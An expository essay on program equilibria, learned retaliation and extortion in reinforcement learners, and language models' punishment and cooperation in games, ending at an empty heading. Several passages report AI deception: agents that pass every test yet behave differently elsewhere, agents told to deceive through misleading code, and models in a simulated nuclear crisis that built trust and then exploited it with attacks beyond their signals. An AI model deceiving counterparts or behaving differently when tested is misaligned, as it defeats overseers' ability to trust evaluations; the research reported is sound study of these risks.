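In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one. His best-known example, often called CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) traces the idea to papers by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

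Suppose Ann and Bob both submit CliqueBot in the $3, $1, $5 prisoner's dilemma. Each program recognises the other as its copy and cooperates, so Ann and Bob get $3 each. If Bob submits anything else, Ann's program defects and he gets at most $1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though they play only once. A mimic can't exploit it, because a program identical to CliqueBot also cooperates. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so letting programs read each other's code doesn't guarantee cooperation.

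CliqueBot is also very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two agents that follow the same rule will defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python.

A sturdier program looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects if it can't find one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains why two such programs don't get stuck waiting for each other. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, if a system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can prove X. Let X be the claim that both programs cooperate. If there is a proof of X, each program finds it and cooperates, which makes X true. The system can therefore prove X, and both programs cooperate, provided they can search through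 long enough proofs.

Other programs simulate their opponent instead of proving things about it. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes one that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. When two of them meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates unconditionally and the rest copy it. If ε is 5%, a program that always defects against this one gets $5 one time in twenty and $1 otherwise. That averages $1.20, compared with the $3 it could get by cooperating.

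### Can language models use each other's code?

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models 239 programs for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings.

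This test doesn't show whether a model can recognise a threat. A program that always cooperates and one that punishes every defection would both count as cooperative, because the partner in the test never defects. Someone deciding whether to defect needs to know which program they are facing.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the language model Kimi K2 write programs to play each other. After each match, every agent saw its opponent's code and could write a new program for the next one. The programs could also read each other's code while they ran, but they did this much less after the first match. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple programs that relied mostly on the opponent's past moves, even though its code was available.

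The researchers told some agents to deceive their opponents, including through misleading code, but these agents didn't earn much more than the agents they played. In simulated competition among the types of agents, a population of cooperative agents could sustain itself in the prisoner's dilemma, but so could a population of deceptive ones. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, agents that maximised their own payoff took over.

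### Who controls the program?

These experiments used short Python programs. A language model's policy is stored in billions of parameters, and nobody can read from them how it will respond to a betrayal. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* notes that players could submit written prompts for a language model to follow. A prompt is easy to read, but it doesn't guarantee what the model will do, because a model told to retaliate may still decide against it after reasoning.

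Testing an agent is an alternative to reading it, but tests may miss the cases that matter. Duclaux and colleagues point out that an agent can behave well on every test and differently elsewhere, so testing works only if the agent can't tell a test from a real interaction.

Bob might also show Ann one program and run another. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always switch to a program that behaves differently but looks the same to the other side, pure program equilibria can produce only the pure Nash equilibria of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Ely and Yilankaya reached a similar conclusion about preferences that nobody can see. In Duclaux and colleagues' simulations with partial information, programs cooperated more when they could learn more about each other.

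Even if Ann can verify the program, its operator may be able to replace it. Suppose a company's negotiating agent rejects anything below $4 and the other side offers $3. If the company can override the agent before the deal falls through, it has to decide whether to give up $3 to carry out the threat. The company then has Jones's problem, even though the agent's policy hasn't changed.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists other commitment devices that machines could use, including reputation systems, contracts, special hardware and handing decisions to a trusted third party. A third party that controlled the agent could stop the company from overriding it. But *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that stronger commitments would also make extortion and brinkmanship easier. Two agents that nobody can override may both carry out disastrous threats.

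### Threats between language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied commitment between agents that could see only each other's records. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, and neither saw the other's signal until the turn was over.

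Payne counted an action as matching the signal if the two were within 50 points of each other on a scale the models couldn't see. The models also rated how credible their opponents' signals were.

| Model | Actions that matched signals | Opponents' ratings: highly credible | Opponents' ratings: not credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 52% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 51% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 21% | 21% |

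The ratings broadly follow the models' behaviour, so opponents noticed at least the difference between Gemini and the other two. But the averages don't show how Claude's behaviour changed as conflict became more serious. It matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, while 60–70% of its more serious actions went beyond what it had announced. In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) describes this as deliberately building trust and then exploiting it.

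The scale may exaggerate the contrast. Low-level options are close together, so a model could signal military exercises but launch a full-scale assault and still count as consistent. Above 200 points, most neighbouring options are more than 50 points apart, so almost any change counts as a mismatch. But the spacing can't explain why nearly all of Claude's mismatches at those levels were in the aggressive direction.

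GPT-5.2 shows why a consistent record can mislead. In games without a deadline, it usually signalled restraint and acted with restraint, and it lost all four games against other models. Its opponents believed its signals and expected it not to fight back. In games with a deadline, it became far more aggressive and won six of eight. Gemini twice predicted that GPT-5.2 would hold back just before it launched a devastating attack. GPT-5.2's parameters were presumably the same throughout, but its conduct depended on the situation. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the time limit may not be the only cause.

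Explicit threats had little visible effect. Payne counted 285 threats of the form "if you do X, I will do Y", and opponents de-escalated on the next turn after only 27% of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and often failed to carry them out, while Claude made 34 and followed through more reliably. Yet opponents de-escalated after 27% of GPT-5.2's threats and 29% of Claude's. There is no figure for how often opponents would have de-escalated without a threat, so these rates may overstate how well the threats worked.

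The rules also penalized giving in. The side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A model could therefore rate a threat as credible and still have good reason to escalate. When Claude played itself, both sides rated each other as highly credible, but the game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as credible and played for 40 turns without using nuclear weapons. This is weak evidence because each pairing played only one game, but it fits the point that a credible threat helps only if the other side has an acceptable way to comply.

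The simulation can't show whether the models would hold grudges on their own. Payne's software reminded them of an opponent's last five turns and kept reminding them of major nuclear betrayals for longer, though those reminders faded by about 15% a turn. If a model stayed suspicious long after a betrayal, the reminders could be the reason.

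## Does reinforcement learning produce retaliation and forgiveness?

Agents can learn to retaliate and forgive from their own rewards alone, though they don't in the simplest setup. When two agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and each learns as if the other's behaviour were fixed, they usually end up defecting in every round. Whether they do better depends on which partners they learn with and how fast each agent learns.

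### Why selfish learners stop cooperating

Suppose an agent loses 1 point when it cooperates and its partner gains 2. Each agent then gets 1 point a round if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one cooperates, it loses 1 point and the defector gains 2.

A simple policy for this game needs only two numbers. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, call them reciprocity, *p*, the chance of cooperating after the partner has cooperated, and forgiveness, *q*, the chance of cooperating after the partner has defected. The difference, *r* = *p* − *q*, measures how much an agent's cooperation depends on its partner's. If an agent cooperates more often, it pays 1 point each time, and its partner's cooperation rises by *r* times as much. Each extra act of cooperation therefore changes the agent's payoff by

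2*r* − 1,

where *r* is the partner's. Cooperating more pays only if the partner's *r* is above one half. If a partner starts with random values of *p* and *q*, that happens only one time in eight.

Suppose both agents start with a *p* of 0.6 and a *q* of 0.4, so that *r* is 0.2 and each extra act of cooperation lowers an agent's own payoff by 0.6 points. In gradient learning, an agent repeatedly makes a small change to its policy in the direction that raises its payoff fastest. Here, with a learning rate of 0.1, the first step lowers *p* to about 0.57 and *q* to about 0.37. If only one agent took this step, its average payoff would rise from 0.50 to 0.52 points a round. But both agents take it, and both payoffs fall to 0.46. Since *r* is still 0.2, the next step lowers both numbers again, and cooperation eventually disappears.

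Larger groups of neural-network agents show the same tendency. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) trained groups of 32 agents in which each agent played only its neighbours in a network. In randomly wired networks, most groups ended in complete mutual defection once more than about a fifth of the possible links existed, even though cooperating gave the partner five times what the cooperator gave up.

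### Learning to influence a learner

The partner is also learning, and it gets a higher payoff from cooperating than from defecting when the agent's *r* is above one half. Raising *r* can therefore benefit the agent later, even if it doesn't increase the agent's immediate payoff.

Jakob Foerster and colleagues built this idea into a method known as LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). An ordinary learner improves its policy against its partner's present policy. A LOLA agent does the following instead:

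1. It predicts how its partner will change its policy in the next learning step.
2. It calculates how a small change in its own policy would alter that step.
3. It changes its policy in the direction that gives it the highest payoff after the partner has learned.

An ordinary learner maximises V(θ₁, θ₂), its payoff when its own parameters are θ₁ and its partner's are θ₂. A LOLA agent maximises V(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the partner's learning step and depends on θ₁.

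According to *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), two LOLA agents learn something close to tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Foerster and colleagues programmed the agents to take their partner's learning into account, but not to retaliate.

A LOLA agent also predicts its partner's next step as if the partner were an ordinary learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes such agents as "arrogant" because each assumes that it can shape its partner without having to adapt to being shaped.

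### From extortion to cooperation

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) replaced LOLA's built-in prediction with trial and error. Their learning-aware agents played a long series of games with the same partner, an ordinary learner that updated its policy after each batch of games. The agents learned from the total reward across the series, so they could discover how their conduct changed the partner's later behavior.

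The agents learned extortion, which means making cooperation worthwhile for the partner while keeping most of the gain. Suppose an agent cooperates 75% of the time after its partner cooperates, and never after its partner defects. The partner gets nothing if it always defects and 0.5 points a round if it always cooperates, so an ordinary learner moves towards cooperating. The extorter then gets 1.25 points a round, more than the 1 point it would get from mutual cooperation.

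When two extorters with this policy meet, neither succeeds. Cooperation dies out because each returns only three quarters of the other's cooperation and neither ever restarts it. But each now faces a partner whose *r* is 0.75, so it can raise its own payoff by cooperating more. In Wolfe and Plotkin's equations, it does this by becoming more forgiving. One learning step at the same rate as before raises *q* from 0 to about 0.11, which brings cooperation back to about 31% of rounds. When Meulemans and colleagues trained two extorters against each other, they found this kind of reversal, and the pair became cooperative.

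An agent learns to extort only if it meets partners that give in. Groups that mixed ordinary and learning-aware agents reached stable cooperation, while groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. No agent in the second kind of group could watch another learn from one game to the next, so none could discover that retaliation changes a partner's behaviour.

This also helps explain LOLA's success. LOLA agents cooperated when they looked only a few learning steps ahead, but when they looked 20 steps ahead, each tried to extort the other and both did badly, like two bargainers who each insist on $6 of the $10.

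The same training method also worked in a game with a separate way to punish. Two agents shared an orchard and a river, and apples grew only if somebody spent time cleaning the river. Either agent could "zap" the other, which usually froze it for five time steps. Zapping earned no reward in itself. Learning-aware agents that had trained in a mixed group zapped each other less than agents trained by other methods, and they divided the cleaning more evenly. It isn't clear whether they still zapped free-riders in particular, since freezing a partner also leaves more apples for the zapper. The low rate could mean that the threat of zapping worked or that the agents had largely stopped using it.

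### Extortion within a single game

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) showed that agents can come to cooperate without being divided into ordinary and learning-aware learners. The agents played 100-round games. Half of each agent's games were against another learning agent, and half were against fixed programs whose probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round was chosen at random. Each agent could see the full history of the current game but was not told which kind of partner it had.

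To do well against so many different programs, an agent has to work out from the early rounds what kind of opponent it has, then adjust its behaviour during the game without any change to its parameters. Adapting this way makes it open to extortion within a single game, just as an ordinary learner is open to extortion over many games.

Weis and colleagues tested each link in this chain separately:

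1. They trained an agent against the fixed programs alone. It learned to find the best reply to each program during a game.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, earning about 0.9 points a round under one training method and about 1.25 under another.
3. They trained two extorters against each other. Both became more cooperative, first within games and then over the course of training.

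In the full setup, both training methods led to cooperation. Cooperation collapsed into mutual defection when the researchers removed the fixed programs. It also collapsed when they told each agent at the start which program it was facing, or that its partner was another learner.

In the second collapse, the label identified a partner as a learner but didn't reveal whether that learner would retaliate. The collapse is therefore only weak evidence against Frank's theory, in which people cooperate because they can recognise each other's dispositions. An agent that already knows what kind of partner it has also has less need to adjust during the game, so the partner's threats have less effect on it.

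Under the second training method, some pairs of extorters began to cooperate but later fell back into mutual defection, depending on their random starting point. The game has a fixed last round, so perfectly calculating players would defect from the start. Weis and colleagues argue that 100 rounds are enough for networks this small to behave as if the game had no end.

### An unforgiving phase

All the agents in Wolfe and Plotkin's study were selfish learners with no foresight and no memory beyond the last round. They started with random policies. In each learning step, 2,500 agents played everyone else and adjusted their *p* and *q*. Every agent had a learning rate of 0.2 in some populations, while in others the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39 with the same average.

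In every population, the average *r* started close to zero, so almost everyone gained by cooperating less, and forgiveness (*q*) soon fell nearly to zero. From then on, only differences in *p* mattered. When everyone learned at the same rate, *p* fell too, and the whole population ended up always defecting. When learning rates varied enough, *p* rose nearly to 1, producing tit-for-tat, and forgiveness then recovered to just under one half.

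The outcome depended on the slow learners, some of whom had started with a high *p* and still had it when forgiveness disappeared. Such agents influence each other strongly because once two of them start cooperating, they continue for many rounds. For an agent with a *p* of 0.9 in the unforgiving phase, one partner like itself outweighs about 40 partners with a *p* of 0.1. A small group of strongly reciprocal agents can therefore make cooperation profitable for its members, even when most of the population defects.

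Forgiveness stops near one half for the same reason cooperation failed at the start. When *p* is 1 and *q* is 0.5, *r* is 0.5 and cooperating more no longer benefits an agent. If agents forgave more than half of defections, their partners would gain by defecting. Wolfe and Plotkin call the final policy generous tit-for-tat. An agent following it always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and does so nearly half the time after its partner defects.

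A population can restore cooperation after a disturbance only if its learning rates vary widely enough. But these agents calculate exactly which change would help them most, while real reinforcement learners have to estimate it from noisy experience, so it is uncertain whether variation in learning rates would help neural networks as much.

### Why responders don't unlearn rejection

Slow learning can also preserve threats in the ultimatum game. A responder who rejects $1 always ends up $1 worse off, so responders should learn to accept low offers. But Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) showed in *Learning To Be Imperfect* that proposers may stop making low offers before that happens.

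Suppose half of all responders reject $1 and everyone accepts $4. Offering $1 earns a proposer $4.50 on average, while offering $4 earns $6, so proposers have a strong reason to offer more. Once only 2% of offers are $1, a responder who rejects them loses an average of 2 cents a game and learns very little from so small a loss.

Gale and colleagues simulated this with 40 units to divide. More successful offers and demands became more common, while a few players kept mistakenly learning behaviour that suited some other game. Every offer and demand was equally common at the start. The final offer depended on which side made more mistakes:

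| Mistakes | Final offer out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Responders make ten times as many | 9 |
| Both sides make equally many | 7 |
| Proposers make ten times as many | 2 or 3 |
| Proposers make a hundred times as many | 1 |

Responders learn to accept low offers because some proposers keep making them by mistake, but responders' own mistakes keep some rejection in the population, which deters low offers. Gale and colleagues expected responders to make more mistakes than proposers, because responders have little to lose when offers are low. When the rate of mistakes depended on what was at stake, the final offer was 9 in every version they ran from this starting point.

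The exact figure means little, because it depends on what the mistaken players do. If mistaken responders mostly accept low offers, the final offer falls. The mutation models discussed earlier have the same weakness. Gale and colleagues also thought that play would eventually reach the $1 outcome, but only after far longer than any experiment lasts.

Gale and colleagues model how strategies spread through a population, but they show that a simple form of individual learning leads to the same equations. Roth and Erev applied simple learning models to the ultimatum game more directly in *Learning in Games* (1995). Gale and colleagues report that Roth and Erev's simulations also spent long periods far from the calm outcome.

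In both the ultimatum game and Wolfe and Plotkin's populations, slow learning works partly as a commitment device, because agents keep an unprofitable habit long enough for others to adapt to it. But in the ultimatum game, repeated low offers would eventually teach responders to accept them, so the threat of rejection lasts only while few proposers make low offers.

### Retaliation that researchers built in

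Other researchers have programmed retaliation directly. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a network that learns which of another agent's actions hurt it most. A fixed rule then penalizes the other agent for those actions, more heavily for worse ones, and also reduces the punisher's own reward.

In their public goods game, five agents can each contribute 1 point to a pool that is tripled and split equally. An agent gets back 0.6 of the point it contributes, so it loses 0.4. If it doesn't contribute, it risks a fine from each of the other four, so contributing is the better choice once the fine is above 0.1. In the experiments, agents cooperated fully when the fine was at least 0.3, even if punishing cost as much as 1.4. At a fine of 0.2, they did so only if punishing cost no more than 0.4. The calculation doesn't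 predict this limit, because an agent bears the cost of punishing whether or not it contributes. It also can't reduce that cost by learning to punish less, since the rule determines when it punishes. Tang and colleagues think that a high cost makes cooperation harder to learn when the fine is small.

The same study shows that punishment is hard to learn without such a rule. In a coin-collecting game, agents trained with several other methods had a punishment action but had to learn how to use it. Most kept taking their partner's coins. One method gave agents extra reward for punishing, and both agents ended up punishing everything and collecting nothing.

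Under Tang and colleagues' rule, an agent also becomes less likely to punish another agent whose defections don't decline. An agent that ignored punishment in nine periods out of ten would be punished for only about 10% of its later defections. This saves the punisher money, but an offender could wait out the punishment, just as Smith could if Jones's temper cooled before he got to court. Switching off this adjustment hardly changed the group's total reward, although that total leaves out what punishers pay.

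Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, built an agent that learns a cooperative policy and a hostile one at the same time. It estimates how well its partner is doing by imagining itself in the partner's position. The two policies then maximise

cooperative: own reward + α × partner's estimated reward
hostile: own reward − α × partner's estimated reward,

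where α sets how much weight the partner's reward gets. A running tally of the partner's cooperation determines which policy the agent follows.

The hostile formula resembles the one Battigalli and colleagues use for anger, but its weight on the other player's payoff is constant instead of growing with frustration, and the tally switches it on. A single such agent got ordinary learners that would otherwise have defected to cooperate, even after the researchers froze its policy. The agent learned how to cooperate and how to do harm, but Morri and colleagues decided that it should answer defection with harm.

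### How commitment-like are these policies?

Another agent's conduct triggers retaliation in every case, so every case has the first mark of a commitment-like state. The cases differ more on the other three marks.

| Policy | Costs the agent when it retaliates | How long it lasts | How others detect it | Source of the retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat and generous tit-for-tat | Usually not | One round | By playing | Learned |
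| Extortion | Only if the partner won't give in | Throughout a game | By playing | Learned |
| Rejecting low offers | Yes | Until low offers become common | From how often responders reject | Left over from earlier behaviour or mistakes |
| Adaptive punishment | Yes | Until it seems ineffective | By being fined | Designed |
| Reciprocal Q-augmentation | It can | As long as the tally indicates that the partner is defecting | By playing | Designed |

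The second column is the most important because an agent in the prisoner's dilemma, like Ann in the repeated game with Bob, gains by defecting against a partner it expects to defect. Retaliation there is not normally costly punishment, so learning to defect in reply to defection is much easier to explain than learning to reject $1. Forgiveness, however, lowers the agent's payoff at the time.

Retaliation does lose an agent points when its partner is ready to cooperate again. Suppose two tit-for-tat agents have been cooperating and one defects by mistake. They then take turns defecting, and each averages 0.5 points a round. If the wronged agent overlooked the mistake, both would go back to earning 1 point a round. An agent that kept retaliating anyway, against that particular partner, would have something like a grudge. Wolfe and Plotkin's agents instead became more forgiving as soon as forgiveness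 earned them more points.

These agents also can't usually recognise a retaliator in advance. They find out by defecting and seeing how the partner responds, which is closer to learning its reputation than to reading an angry face. Weis and colleagues' agents do this within a few rounds, but they don't remember a partner from one game to the next. To test for a grudge, researchers would have to let agents remember a partner that had betrayed them, have that partner start cooperating again, and see whether the agents kept punishing it even when this reduced their own reward.

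## Do language models punish at a cost and keep punishing?

Some language models give up points to punish a stranger for being unfair, even in a one-shot game where punishing can't benefit them. They also retaliate in repeated games, but retaliation there often earns them points, so it is weaker evidence of a commitment-like state.

### Paying to punish a stranger

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 model agents with 1,159 people, who together made 796,100 decisions. In the game, two players earn 30 points together and one of them divides the points, with splits ranging from 15:15 to 20:10 in the divider's favour. An observer with 10 points of her own can then reduce the divider's earnings to zero by giving up a set number of her points, which varies from 0 to 9. The other player gets nothing extra. Every round involves new players, so the observer can't gain a reputation.

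The agents ran on two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1, and two other models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek's V3. Liu and colleagues ran 1,017 agents on each model and gave each agent the age, gender and psychological test scores of a different human participant.

All four models punished more than people did. The odds that o3-mini would punish were nearly 12 times as high as a person's, and R1's were about 45 times as high. If people punished 30% of the time, o3-mini would punish about 83% of the time and R1 about 95%.

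People punished more as the split became more unequal. The models' punishment jumped when the split went from 15:15 to 16:14, then stayed about as high through 20:10.

The price of punishing also affected the models less than it affected people. Each extra 3 points cut people's odds of punishing by more than half. The two reasoning models responded to the price more than the other two models did, but less than people did. GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more.

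### Should an angry agent ignore the price?

The commitment theory predicts that an angry agent will punish even when doing so brings losses a calculating agent wouldn't accept. In this game, a calculating observer would never give up anything to punish, so a divider who knew the observer was calculating could safely take 20 points.

But an observer can deter the divider even if she punishes only when the price is low. Suppose the divider cares only about points, and every price from 0 to 9 is equally likely. If the observer will pay at most 1 point, she punishes two times in ten, so taking 20 points earns the divider 16 on average, more than the 15 he gets from an even split. If she will pay up to 2 points, she punishes three times in ten and his average falls to 14, so he divides the points evenly.

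An observer who punishes at any price also deters him, but when somebody is unfair anyway, she pays 4.5 points on average, compared with 0.3 for the observer with a limit of 2. Frank's comparison of emotion to a tax also implies a limit, since Jones would go to court only if his outrage outweighed the expense. People's gradual response to the price fits such a limit better than the models' weak response does.

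The jump at 16:14 is also hard to explain as anger. In the model by Battigalli and colleagues, frustration grows with disappointment, so a 20:10 split should provoke more anger than a 16:14 split. Punishing both splits equally also gives a determined cheat no reason to take 16 rather than 20. If he expects punishment 80% of the time either way, he averages 3.2 points by taking 16 and 4 points by taking 20.

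Liu and colleagues suggest that the models may apply a learned rule to punish unfairness, with little adjustment for the circumstances. Points are also worth nothing to a model, but that can't fully explain the models' behavior, because people responded strongly to the price of punishing even though 9 points were worth less than a tenth of a yuan.

Li and Shirado's results also fit a learned rule about protecting others, since GPT-4o punished far more often on others' behalf than when it was the victim. Anger about its own losses would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

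The personas could also have affected the results. They included scores for sensitivity to injustice and emotional reactivity, which may have hinted at the experiment's purpose. When Liu and colleagues removed the personas, the agents' pattern of emotion and punishment became less like people's. So the personas probably don't explain why the models differed from people, though they may have affected how closely punishment followed emotion.

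Assigning a model a character can change how it plays. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tested strategies written by several models under different instructions. GPT-5.4 Mini's strategies always cooperated with each other when it was told to write cooperative ones, but cooperated less than 1% of the time when it was told to write aggressive ones.

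### Does reporting an emotion cause punishment?

Before deciding whether to punish, each agent in the main study rated how pleasant or unpleasant its emotion was, and how intense. Agents punished more when they rated their emotion as more unpleasant. The correlation between pleasantness and punishment was −0.73 for o3-mini and −0.62 for R1, compared with −0.19 for people. As the price of punishing rose, emotion had less influence on punishment in people but more in the two reasoning models.

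Liu and colleagues then left out the emotion questions, and both people and models punished less. Answering the questions nearly doubled people's odds of punishing. The effect was about as large for o3-mini and larger for the other three models.

Asking models about emotion makes them punish more, which Liu and colleagues treat as causal evidence that models use emotion-like states to make decisions. But a model's answer becomes part of the text it continues from, so after it reports strong displeasure, punishing is more consistent with what it has already written. The effect therefore doesn't show that the model had an emotion-like state before it was asked.

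A further test replaced the emotion questions with simple sums, which participants answered on the same kind of grid. The sums didn't increase punishment, but Liu and colleagues report results for this test only for people. Running the same test on models would show whether they respond to the emotional content or to any interruption. Even then, we would have to look inside the model to tell whether it has an internal state or is producing a consistent story.

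### Punishment in newer experiments

None of the four models is current, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with 2026 models. The closest newer evidence comes from public goods games in which agents can pay to reduce each other's earnings.

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), agents spent points on punishment in a median of 97% of runs, at a median of 2.5 points per agent per round. Two models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, never spent any.

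Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent the most on punishment, even though punishment is supposed to raise contributions. The correlation alone doesn't show that punishment caused the decline, since agents may have punished more because contributions were already falling.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters and found that some punished generous contributors more than stingy ones. Only the 32-billion-parameter model mainly punished low contributors. Agents that were punished in one round didn't punish more in the next. Agents spend points to punish generous contributors, but this punishment lacks the first mark of a commitment-like state because another agent's misconduct doesn't trigger it.

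### Does one betrayal end cooperation?

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent retaliates by defecting. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4 play ten rounds against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the rest. Each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the other player got nothing. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the other nine.

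This was profitable, even though it looks like a grudge. GPT-4 earned 90 points, but would have earned only 72 if it had forgiven the program immediately. When the researchers told it in advance that the program would defect once and then cooperate, GPT-4 defected in every round and earned even more.

Greed alone doesn't explain GPT-4's play, because it also cooperated in all ten rounds with a program that always cooperated, earning 80 points when it could have earned 100 by defecting. So a single defection changed how it treated a partner for the rest of the game. But the researchers got it to cooperate again just by telling it that the other player sometimes made mistakes.

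Other early models were more forgiving. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that three models rarely defected first. An overview, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), describes two of them, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, as especially forgiving when opponents rarely defected.

### How models respond to each outcome

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments using the $3, $1, $5 prisoner's dilemma, with points instead of dollars. Language models played against each other and against simple programs such as tit-for-tat. After each round, the game had a fixed chance of ending, and the models knew that chance. Strategies that scored above average gained copies in the next phase, and those that scored below average lost copies.

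The researchers summarised each model's play in a "strategic fingerprint", the chance that it cooperated after each possible outcome of the previous round:

| Model | Chance of ending after each round | Both cooperated | Only the opponent defected | Only the model defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 99.2% | 15.5% | 33.3% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 25% | 99.5% | 18.5% | 55.9% | 16.0% |
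| GPT-4o mini | 75% | 100% | 16.7% | No cases | No cases |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 99.2% | 3.4% | 20.2% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25% | 98.1% | 1.7% | 12.8% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | 98.7% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 39.7% |

Claude played only in a tournament with the other two models, a program that tried to infer its opponent's strategy, and one that moved at random. It was the most forgiving of the three models there too. After being cheated, Claude cooperated 62.6% of the time, GPT-4o mini 47.3% and Gemini 9.1%.

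Gemini could lose points by being unwilling to forgive. Suppose its partner plays tit-for-tat but defects once by mistake, and the game has a 10% chance of ending after each round. From then on, Gemini can expect 30 points if it forgives the mistake and about 26 if it plays tit-for-tat too. But against a partner that moves at random, defecting is always better. The fingerprints combine all these partners, so we can't tell from them how often Gemini retaliated when forgiving would have earned it more points.

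They may also reflect which players were in the tournament. In one tournament, the researchers kept reintroducing a program that moved at random, and Gemini's forgiveness rose from 3.4% to 11.0%. Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret this as adaptation to a noisier environment. However, Gemini's prompt contained only the rules, the chance of the game ending and the history with the current opponent, so it didn't show that the random program kept coming back. A different mix of partners seems a better explanation, as does chance, since each tournament ran only once.

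### What happens when the future shrinks?

In this game, the threat of permanent defection can sustain cooperation if there is at least a 50% chance of another round. In the tournaments, Gemini cooperated in 85% of its moves when that chance was 90%, 77% when it was 75%, and only 2% when it was 25%, below the 50% threshold.

The explanations that Gemini wrote before each move also suggest calculation. In the shortest games, nearly all the sampled explanations mentioned how long the game might last. In one case, Gemini miscalculated the expected length as four rounds instead of 1.33, and it cooperated. The mistake came with a different move, which is some evidence that the written reasoning affected the decision.

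GPT-4o mini cooperated in 88%, 87% and 96% of its moves, with the highest rate in the shortest games. It may be committed to cooperating, or it may be bad at taking into account the chance that a game will end. One of its explanations included the 75% chance that the game would end, followed by an argument for cooperating to build trust.

GPT-4o mini's cooperation led to its elimination by the third of that tournament's five phases, while Gemini went from 2 of the 24 places to 16. When games had a 10% chance of ending after each round, GPT-4o mini went from 2 places to 3 and Gemini stayed at 2. Frank's theory would predict that a committed cooperator would do badly in the shorter games, because most ended after one round and partners couldn't recognise its disposition beforehand.

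In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models, including newer ones, and told them that most games would last ten rounds. In the games that tested cooperation, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Against a tit-for-tat partner in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating until the last round and then defecting earns the most, because the partner can't retaliate after the game ends.

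Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round, compared with 10–20% for people in similar experiments. Affonso suggests that Claude models may treat cooperation as an end in itself, but acknowledges that they may not reason backwards from the last round. The ending may have mattered even less than the 56.9% suggests, because some opponents had been defecting. Across all rounds, Opus cooperated 92.8% of the time after an opponent cooperated and 4.5% after one defected. At those rates, it would have cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round if about 59% of its opponents had cooperated in round nine. The newest models played each opponent only once per game, so the exact figures are uncertain.

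Cooperation late in a game is informative only if the model knows the end is near. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports cooperation rates of 89–95% through the last of 15 rounds, but the prompt never told the models how long the game would last. An earlier version of the paper wrongly compared this behaviour with what perfectly calculating players would do if they knew which round was last.

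### Is the retaliation bound or calculated?

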